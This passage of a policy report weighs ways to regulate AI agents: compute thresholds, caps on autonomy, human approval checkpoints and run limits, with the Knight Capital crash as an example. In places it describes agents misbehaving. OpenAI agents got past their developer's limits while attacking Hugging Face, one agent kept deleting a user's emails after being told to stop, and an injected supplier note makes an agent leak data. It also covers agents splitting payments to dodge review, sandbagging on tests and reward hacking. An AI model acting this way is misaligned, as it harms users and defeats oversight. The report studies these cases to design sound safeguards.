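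California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have the same weakness, since they use 10^26 FLOPs to decide which models face safety duties. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead since June 2026, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. At the rate of progress in Aguirre's example, a tenfold cut would postpone the problem by about two and a half years.

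A limit might last longer if it measured something closer to capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers this a valuable research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability and GPT-4.5 only 137, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

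Kaplan also worries that if a law limited only the first stage of training, developers could train a smaller model and then use far more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the underlying model got larger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Aguirre's cap would close this loophole because it counts both stages.

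Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating data as well as for the final training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) therefore propose limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the accounts. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The limit would slow the whole field, but it would not distinguish the refund desk from a chatbot, because it regulates companies instead of the systems they build.

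### Limits on agency or autonomy alone

Boddy and Joseph would use their internal probes to enforce two limits based on agency alone. One would vary by sector, so that even a very capable system would have to run with low agency in a sensitive setting. The other would be an absolute ceiling, comparable to an emission standard, and nobody could develop or deploy a system that exceeded it.

Boddy and Joseph suggest no figure for the ceiling, and their scale would make one hard to choose. They would calibrate it so that one unit of adjustment moved a probe's score by one standard deviation on a set of test cases. A regulator could then tell how unusual a system was among those cases, but not at what point it became dangerous. They hope to find out how much agency it takes before systems start to pursue the wrong goals, but nobody has done that work yet.

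Sector limits are more practical because they can account for how much harm a mistake could do. A refund system and a power-grid controller could have different limits even if both ran on the same model. But someone must decide which sector a system belongs to. Boddy and Joseph offer the EU AI Act's risk categories as a possible guide, which depend on a system's intended purpose. To avoid relying on intent, a law would have to assign each system to a sector by where people actually use it.

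Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should not be Developed*, would ban one kind of agent. They work at Hugging Face, the company that the OpenAI agents attacked the following year. They describe five levels, according to how much of a program the AI model controls:

1. The model produces text and has no influence on what the program does next.
2. It chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
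3. It chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. It decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

In the paper, only a system at the fifth level that can go beyond preset constraints is "fully autonomous" and should not exist. At the first four levels, developers control which code the system can reach, so they can block a dangerous connection in advance. A system that writes its own code can create security holes its developers never foresaw. This is the paper's best argument, and in the later attack on Hugging Face, agents got past the limits their developer had set.

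The broader claim that risk rises with autonomy has less support. Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy and safety. For some, such as efficiency, they found that greater autonomy brought both benefits and risks. Their argument is careful, but they did not measure how often systems at each level of autonomy cause harm.

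They also recall that in 1980 American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. It took people comparing different warning systems to expose the false alarm. That is a strong reason to have a person check before anyone launches a missile. But those computers did not write their own code, so the incident has little to do with software that does.

The refund desk would be at about the third level, because its language model chooses how to pay and how much, while the scheduler decides whether to continue. A coding assistant whose user approved every command would be at the fifth level, because it writes and runs new code. A ban at the fifth level might therefore cover the supervised assistant, depending on how the law defined "preset constraints", but it would allow the unsupervised refund desk.

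### The case against a cap

The most obvious objection is that a cap would sacrifice some of the benefits of AI. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" of fully autonomous agents, but speed is one, as Gwern argued. Aguirre's fuller answer is that narrow tools and passive general systems could provide nearly everything people want. For example, scientists already know how to do medical research, and good tools would help them do it faster. Aguirre admits that cures would still take longer than without a cap, which he calls a "real cost".

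A cap would delay the benefits of AGI, but it can be lifted later, whereas the harm from rushing may be irreversible. If AGI turns out to be safe, almost everyone can still enjoy the benefits after a delay of a few years. This argument is weaker for a delay of several decades, because many people would die of diseases that AGI might have cured. The case for a cap is therefore stronger if it comes with a review date and clear criteria for lifting it.

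Another objection is that the thresholds are arbitrary. Every legal threshold is somewhat arbitrary, including a speed limit, and Aguirre presents the computation caps as starting points to adjust. The tiers are harder to defend on this point, because a system that moved from strong in two properties to strong in three would go from simple registration to needing permission before training. No existing measure of autonomy is precise enough to place borderline systems reliably. Boddy and Joseph suggest that insurers charge more as agency rises, which would avoid this sudden jump, but insurers would also need a reliable measure.

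Companies would also try to stop just below the line. If the line marks the start of serious danger, that means the law has worked. But a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations to stay inside a safe harbour may have given up very little capability. Kaplan's objection to pretraining loss suggests measuring something customers pay for. They don't pay for a low loss, so a developer could make it look worse and lose almost nothing, whereas a developer that made its finished product less capable would lose sales.

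Relabelling is even easier. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that limits on research need a definition that still works when companies rearrange or rename their activities to escape it. The same requirement applies equally to the tiers. Westover and Sheffield would accept covering some harmless work in order to miss less dangerous work. For Aguirre's safe harbours, this would mean refusing the exemption in doubtful cases.

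A company could also divide a general agent into parts and claim an exemption for each. Aguirre approves of systems built from separate parts, provided that people can follow and control what the whole system does. The retailer's refund desk could fail that condition even if nobody was trying to evade the law. Its classifier and payment interface are narrow, its scheduler is weak, and a lenient inspector might accept its language model as passive. Each supplier could have an approved safety case, yet the assembled desk would still spend money without anyone's approval. To prevent this, an exemption would have to lapse when someone connected the exempt part to a system that could act on its output.

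## Do mandatory human checkpoints work?

Regulating the payment instead of the system could also stop the refund desk from spending money unchecked. A checkpoint rule lists consequential actions, such as paying money or deleting records, and requires software to stop before each one until a person approves it. Because the rule depends only on the action, nobody has to decide whether the retailer meant to build an agent or whether its desk has enough agency to count as one.

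The checkpoint at the refund desk would be built into the payment interface. When the language model proposes a £100 refund, the interface holds the money and shows a clerk the amount, the recipient, the complaint and any earlier attempts to settle it. The clerk approves, changes or refuses the payment, and the interface records who decided, when, and what they saw.

The software around the model has to enforce the checkpoint, because a model may ignore an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. An approval should also apply only to the exact action the reviewer saw, so that the agent cannot change details such as the recipient afterwards.

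### Which actions belong on the list

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives detailed official advice on this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) suggests requiring approval for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
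- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's work
- actions that users want to check themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount

A statute could name the first two fairly easily. The third requires software that can recognise what is normal, and the fourth mainly protects the user.

People seem to find it easier to agree on what a tool does than on how autonomous a system is. Yan had three people label 120 software tools from their descriptions, including whether each tool could affect other people, money or the physical world. Their agreement on that question was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa. The researchers in the code inspection pilot reached only 0.30 on the same statistic when they scored systems' actions for autonomy. Yan's labellers didn't run the tools, so they couldn't tell whether the descriptions were true, but the result is encouraging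 for anyone who wants inspectors to reach the same answer.

Broad categories also cover many harmless actions, since a £2 refund is a payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user could undo the particular action, instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky. Dayos, a company whose practice IMDA describes, similarly scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, although a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A law could use the same three criteria, but each firm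 would be assessing its own software, so a regulator would have to check the assessments.

Lists work badly for tools that can do almost anything. A rule can name the refund desk's payment interface because it does only one job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which draws on 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. An agent that writes its own code could delete a database inside an action labelled "run script", and the checkpoint would have to be at the database to catch the deletion.

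### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

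Article 14 requires people to approve an action in advance only when it is based on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system's intended purpose determines whether the article covers it, and its autonomy then helps determine how much oversight it needs. The refund desk is not high-risk, so Article 14 does not cover it. The article does not yet bind any other system either, because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

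Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a provider must either build oversight measures into its system or tell the deployer which ones to adopt, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to adopt them. The deployer mainly has to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent people. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A warning in the supplier's manual will not help much if a retailer gives one clerk a thousand approvals a day.

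An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to a rule based on autonomy. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right applies regardless of what the developer intended. But Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that, read literally, the rule does not apply if a human is even nominally involved. Regulators have responded that the involvement must be "meaningful" and not just a rubber stamp. Seven of the 41 policies Green surveyed require meaningful oversight, but none of the seven defines it.

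Singapore's framework is closer to a true checkpoint rule, but it is voluntary. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a law firm's summary, describes the first version, published on 22 January 2026, as a best-practice guide. IMDA published the current version on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. It is aimed at any organisation that deploys agents, for any purpose. It advises firms to keep approval requests short, make the risk clear and block the action by default if the approver is unreachable. It also advises them to track how often reviewers refuse and how quickly they answer, because very few refusals or very fast answers may mean that nobody is reading the requests. Few refusals may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

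### Whether people catch the errors

Green reviewed research on human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do it reliably. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk-scoring software, they often do so to detain defendants it recommended releasing. Green fears that checkpoints create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Green would instead require the agency to show beforehand that its proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval.

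Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, which a reviewer often cannot verify. Even when a reviewer can check a fact, such as whether an account belongs to the customer, the effort involved still matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

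The choice of participants also affects the results. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their real work, while five of the nine used online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer.

Three experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to requests from AI agents. In the largest, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with Claude Code, which asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more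 requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Anthropic was arguing for replacing most approval requests with this check, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so 13.6% may understate what a careful professional would catch. The decline over long sessions is more worrying, because a clerk at a refund desk would face the same monotony.

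Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what they could see. Those who saw an ordinary prompt describing the next action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 33%. A fourth group, which saw the same facts as in the log but arranged to show what the steps added up to, approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from having more information. The extra benefit of the arrangement is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse.

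Yan tested 113 people without a software background on a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and another relied on automated review. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The third design most resembles a checkpoint law, and it did worst. It cut requests from 18 to about 11 but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than asking people to approve every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

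The table compares the three experiments. The percentages for Yan are worked out from the published counts and differences.

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One in a session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect shown | Half | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |
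| Yan, rules by category | 7 of 18 | About 40% |

People stopped a larger share of bad requests when such requests were common. The tasks and participants also differed, so rarity may not be the cause, but that explanation would fit the decline Anthropic saw after a long run of safe requests. Bad requests are rare in most real work, so the higher figures in the table seem to overstate how often people would stop them in practice.

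Records of real use also suggest that many people stop reading approval requests. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, although most of those actions are probably safe. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had turned approval off, and 31 involved prompts that did not explain what a command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

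### A day at the refund desk

Suppose the refund desk takes 2,000 actions a day, counting every lookup, draft, message and payment, and a clerk needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 16 to 39 seconds. Reviewing every action would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, the whole working day of two clerks. Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, a clerk who reviewed only the irreversible actions would have 16 to check, which would take 8 minutes.

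But nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work, whereas a refund desk's job is to pay people, and IMDA lists payments as irreversible. If 500 of the 2,000 actions are payments, reviewing every payment takes 4 hours and 10 minutes. The retailer could exempt payments of up to £20. If 400 of the payments are for £15 and 100 are for £100, the clerk would review only the £100 payments, which takes 50 minutes.

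Suppose 5 of those 100 payments are wrong. At the rates Hossain and colleagues measured, a clerk with an ordinary prompt would let through 2 or 3 of them, and a clerk who saw the combined effect would let through about 1. The better-informed clerk would also refuse more valid refunds, 13 or 14 of the 95 instead of 8. That trade-off is reasonable if a colleague quickly rechecks each refusal, but poor if the refusal is final.

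These calculations assume that a clerk with fewer requests will read each one at least as carefully. Anthropic's results for long sessions support this, but Yan's participants blocked less under their own rules, even though they had fewer requests. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

### Harm in small pieces

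With a £20 threshold, the refund desk makes 400 payments a day that no clerk reads. If it began overpaying each one by £3, the retailer would lose £1,200 a day, or £438,000 a year. Fraudsters who learned about the threshold could keep every claim below it.

The desk might also learn to avoid its own checkpoint. A £100 refund has to wait for a clerk, but five £20 credits go through immediately. If past cases in the store closed sooner when payments were split, a language model that follows precedent may start to propose split payments, even though nobody asked it to evade review. Applying the threshold to the total paid in each case would prevent this particular workaround.

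Harm can also build up over a chain of steps. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

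Showing where the file came from seemed to help. Volunteers who saw the combined effect approved 22 of 80 requests of this kind, while those who had the log approved 29 of 80. But when the violation depended on a link across several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30. The researchers' tracking software was more effective when it blocked suspect actions itself. In a separate test with one agent, this blocking cut the share of unsafe effects that actually happened from 43% to 5%.

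Tracking a single chain would not reveal a £3 overpayment repeated across hundreds of customers, but the retailer could sample payments, as Dayos does. Suppose a clerk spends 10 minutes a day checking 20 small payments, and 2% of all small payments are wrong. The chance of finding at least one error in a day's sample is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Over a week of 140 checks, it is 94%. Sampling would probably uncover the problem within days, if the clerk can recognise an error. It would not stop the payments made before then, but that is tolerable when each payment is £15.

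### Approving or intervening

Anthropic argues that lawmakers should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Such a requirement, it says, "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its experienced users more often let actions run without approving each one, but they also interrupt more often. Its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

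Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run with fewer interruptions, but its argument is plausible for software. A programmer can let an agent work for an hour, then test the code and discard it if it fails. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise this way, and that the practice may spread more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

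The case for mandatory approval is that later intervention can come too late. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Someone watching the logs might have seen the deletion only after it had happened. The paper also criticises Article 14's stop button because an agent that places orders or makes transactions may have no safe state to return to. Requiring a person to approve the deletion of a live system at least gives them a chance to prevent it.

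The two views conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to having people approve every action, while a checkpoint law would cover only a short list of actions. Anthropic also advises its users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, even with the automated check running.

Approval suits actions that are rare, hard to undo and easy to judge from one screen, such as a £5,000 refund or an email to every customer. Intervention suits long runs of reversible steps whose results someone can test before they take effect. When many small decisions follow from one plan, a person could approve the plan. For example, a manager at the retailer could approve the policy "offer store credit first" once, instead of reading hundreds of drafts that apply it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests for individual actions, so they seem to give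 plans more thought, although some of the rejected plans may have been matters of taste.

Neither approach suits the £15 refunds, because there are too many for a clerk to approve carefully and each payment goes through before anyone can intervene. A daily limit built into the payment interface would cap the loss even if nobody was watching.

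## Can limits on running time, steps and spending hold?

A daily limit on payments is one kind of run limit. The payment interface totals the payments it has made since midnight without a clerk's approval, and refuses any payment that would take the total past, say, £7,500. Like a checkpoint, the limit applies regardless of what the retailer meant to build.

Other run limits differ in what they count and where they count it. Tokens, in the third row of the table, are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

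| What the limit counts | Where the counter sits | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a run | The software that runs the agent's loop | Endless retries of a failed action | Work that carries on in the next run |
| Elapsed time | The scheduler | Runs that hang or drag on | Damage done quickly |
| Tokens or computation | The model provider or data centre | Heavy use of the model | Cheap actions with large effects |
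| Money | The model provider for running costs, the payment interface for payouts | A huge bill or a huge total payout | Harm that costs nothing, such as deleting records |
| Copies running at once | The orchestration or the provider's account system | Crowds of agents on one job | One agent working for months |
| Life of a permission | The service that issued the password or key | Systems that everyone has forgotten | Anything done before the permission expires |

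Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude Code, already lets developers cap how many steps an agent takes and how much it spends on the model. Neither cap applies unless the developer sets it, and an agent without limits runs until it stops requesting tools.

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a spending cap for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. Avilla asked an agent for a market report and capped its spending at 10 cents. The agent ran a script and ten web searches in about 14 seconds, then paused before it had written anything. It had spent 12 cents, exceeding the cap because the platform enforces it only between requests to the model. Avilla raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished the report for $1.83 in total.

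That cap counts only the cost of running the model. The refund desk could send a fraudster £40,000 while using tokens that cost a few pence, so a useful spending limit has to count refunds as well.

Expiry dates are particularly useful against accidental agency because they work even if nobody knows that an agent exists. Claude Code deletes a session's recurring tasks after seven days, which Anthropic says is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. If the desk's access to the payment interface expired every month, someone at the retailer would have to find out what was using it before renewing it, unless the engineer had automated the renewal.

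### Forty-eight runs a day

Suppose the retailer limits the desk to 50 steps per run, and the scheduler starts a run every half hour. The desk can then take 50 × 48 = 2,400 steps a day. Its store of past cases survives each restart, so it can continue in the next run from where it stopped. The limit would have some effect if every run started from nothing, because the desk would have to work out again what it had already tried.

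Real products work this way. OpenClaw, software for running a personal AI agent, wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, and keeps the history of earlier runs. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar feature that sends a recurring instruction into the same conversation. OpenClaw's users can save money by starting each run without the earlier history, but the agent can still read a checklist file and will edit it if asked. It could therefore leave notes for its next run.

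A developer can also create the problem with a single kit. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the step limit in its kit applies to one run, while a separate feature loads the earlier conversation before each new run. A developer who combined these ordinary features might never notice that an agent could continue the same task across several runs, with the step count starting over each time.

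Helper agents and copies multiply the total again. If each run can start ten helpers with 50 steps each, a run and its helpers can take 550 steps, and the desk can take 26,400 a day. If the retailer runs five copies of the desk during the Christmas backlog, they can take 132,000 steps a day without any run or helper exceeding its own 50-step limit.

Current products close some of these gaps. The spending cap in Anthropic's Agent SDK includes what helper agents spend and applies to the total across messages, although clearing the conversation resets that total. The step limit is weaker because its count can restart when a new message is waiting. Anthropic also limits restarts for tasks that run on its own servers. It rejects any schedule more frequent than hourly, limits how many runs can start in an hour, and counts every run against the owning account's usage allowance. An hourly schedule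 would halve the desk's daily total to 1,200 steps.

The better solution is to set the limit for a period instead of a run, and to count every restart, helper and copy towards it. For example, the retailer could allow the whole desk 1,000 steps a day, but someone would then have to decide what belongs to the desk.

### What counts as one system

If the engineer split the desk into one for shoes and one for coats, each might get its own 1,000 steps. A regulator could prevent this by counting together all software that shares a memory, but the engineer could split the store of past cases too. Counting together all agents with the same goal, as the procedure in *Discovering Agents* does, would be harder to evade, but an inspector would have to experiment on the desks before knowing which limit applied.

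Counting by the customer's account with the model provider is much easier, and it automatically includes helpers and copies. But the retailer could avoid the limit by buying models from two providers. Counting by legal owner would prevent that, but it would put the refund desk under the same limit as the retailer's warehouse software and website. A bank with thousands of agents would also need a far higher limit than a shoe shop.

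For refunds, the best place to count is the payment interface. Every copy of the desk has to go through it to spend money, so the retailer can't raise the total by dividing up the software. This counter covers only money, though, and emails or deleted records would need a different one.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why it matters whether a limit covers each agent or all of them together. A step limit on each of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that used the message board would have allowed the group about 1,200 times that many steps. A limit on the whole evaluation would have been tighter, but OpenAI had no reason to count the agents as one system while it believed they were working in isolation.

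### Budgets that buy more each year

Even a well-designed limit on computation becomes less restrictive as software improves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They modelled capability as *k* × log *F* + *b*, where *F* is the computation used in training and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated that *k* was 0.168 and that *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

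At that rate, the amount of work a fixed budget allows doubles in about 4.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 6). A computation limit that let the desk settle 100 difficult cases a day this January would let it settle 600 a day next January.

This example assumes that running a model gets cheaper as fast as training one, which Ho and colleagues did not measure. Their estimate for training is also very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. At the top of that range, the amount a fixed budget could buy would double about every two months.

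A limit on what a system spends on computation also loosens because chips get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, and gives an older estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. Even these slower rates together would multiply what the money buys by 3.9 a year, doubling it in about six months.

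Step limits also restrict an agent less when it can do more in each step. In Avilla's demonstration, for example, a single script started ten searches. Time limits restrict agents less as models get faster.

A regulator could compensate by cutting the limit on a schedule, but the schedule would depend heavily on the estimated rate. Ho and colleagues estimated rates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year for three families of Meta's Llama models. After one year, a limit of 600 units would fall to 150, 120 or 30, depending on which family the regulator used.

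Indexing the limit to measured results would be more reliable. Every three months, an inspector could give the best systems a standard set of tasks, measure how much they complete within the current budget, and lower the budget until they complete only as much as the best systems did when the limit began. The tasks should come from the sector in question, because a single capability score can mislead. On one coding test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Developers would have a reason to make their systems underperform on the test, so the inspector would need to try improving the systems' performance before measuring it.

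The refund desk's limit doesn't need indexing if it applies to the total value of refunds. A better model makes each refund cheaper to process, but a £7,500 limit still allows only £7,500 of refunds. Indexing is mainly useful for general agents whose results can't be measured in a common unit.

### How financial markets limit trading software

Financial regulators have required hard limits on automated systems for over a decade. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that brokers' controls must block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset financial threshold. The controls must also reject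 apparent duplicates and orders of an abnormal price or size.

The rule covers every order, "whether entered manually by a trader or generated automatically by a computer", so the SEC does not have to decide how autonomous a trading program is or what its developer intended.

Several details of the rule address problems that also arise with AI agents. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of its financial limits, so customers cannot raise their own. A broker that uses separate control systems for different exchanges must coordinate them, so that a customer does not get a fresh allowance at each exchange. The broker chooses the threshold, but it should be able to justify that figure and show how it meaningfully limits the possible loss. Matrix Executions, for example, applies a daily limit to each client as a whole. Once a client reaches the limit, the firm rejects orders that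 would increase the total, and it resets the count overnight.

European rules define algorithmic trading by automation. Trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines individual parameters of an order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has clarified that this applies even where people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. Under a similar rule, a retailer could not avoid regulation by having a clerk click "approve".

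*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires trading firms to cap the value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. Their systems must also count how many times a trading strategy has run and switch off automatically after a set number. This counter is close to what the refund desk needs, because restarting the strategy adds to the count instead of resetting it. Trading venues also limit how many orders each member can send per second and can suspend a member's access, under rules reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*.

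### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012 because its software kept sending unintended orders, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

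In late July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, that server received the signal and began sending child orders without stopping. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg there as well.

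The account where Knight's unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million position limit, which could have helped if Knight had connected it to anything that could block an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits or send alerts. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. At a steady rate of growth, those positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

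The Market Access Rule was already in force, so the disaster is evidence that a rule is not enough unless the limit can stop the software. The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule and fined it $12 million. The trading loss harmed the firm much more than the fine, pushing it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

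Power Peg was not an AI agent. It didn't adapt to anything, and it would fail the test for agency in *Discovering Agents*. A limit on total exposure would still have stopped it, which is an advantage over rules that cover only systems above some level of agency.

Trading limits still have gaps. A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets led ESMA and national regulators to review firms' controls in 2024, as Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* recounts. When ESMA (2026) published new guidance in February, it named pre-trade controls among the areas that national regulators had supervised differently.

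### What AI agents lack

Hard limits work in trading partly because only certain licensed firms can send orders directly to an exchange, so everyone else has to go through a firm whose controls the regulator can inspect. Each order also has a price and a size, so a broker can add up a thousand different orders and compare the total with a threshold in dollars. The broker also knows which customer sent each order.

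Most AI agents have no such gateway. The retailer can rent a language model from any of several companies or run a freely available one on its own computers. Agents' actions also have no common unit, since sending a reminder and deleting a customer database might each take one step. A website that receives requests from a hundred agents may be unable to tell whether they all work for the same person.

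Some of the infrastructure resembles a gateway. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) argues that client-server architecture already addresses several legal worries about AI agents, arguably better than the law does for human agents. A program such as a shopping agent (the client) has to request whatever it needs from another computer (the server). A shop's server can refuse an order or slow down a customer who sends too many. But it normally receives only the requests made to that shop, so an agent that places one order at each of a thousand shops would stay within every shop's limit.

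The refund desk meets the conditions fairly well because its payments go through regulated financial firms, in pounds, from an account in the retailer's name. Trading is therefore a good precedent for agents that spend money, but a much weaker one for agents that write software or send messages, because nobody has defined a unit for the harm they might do.

### Useful long tasks and harmful short ones

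Critics can object that run limits restrict the wrong thing. Valuable research might take an agent days, while Knight's router ruined the company in 45 minutes, and a single command can delete a database. A limit high enough to allow the research would not prevent the deletion.

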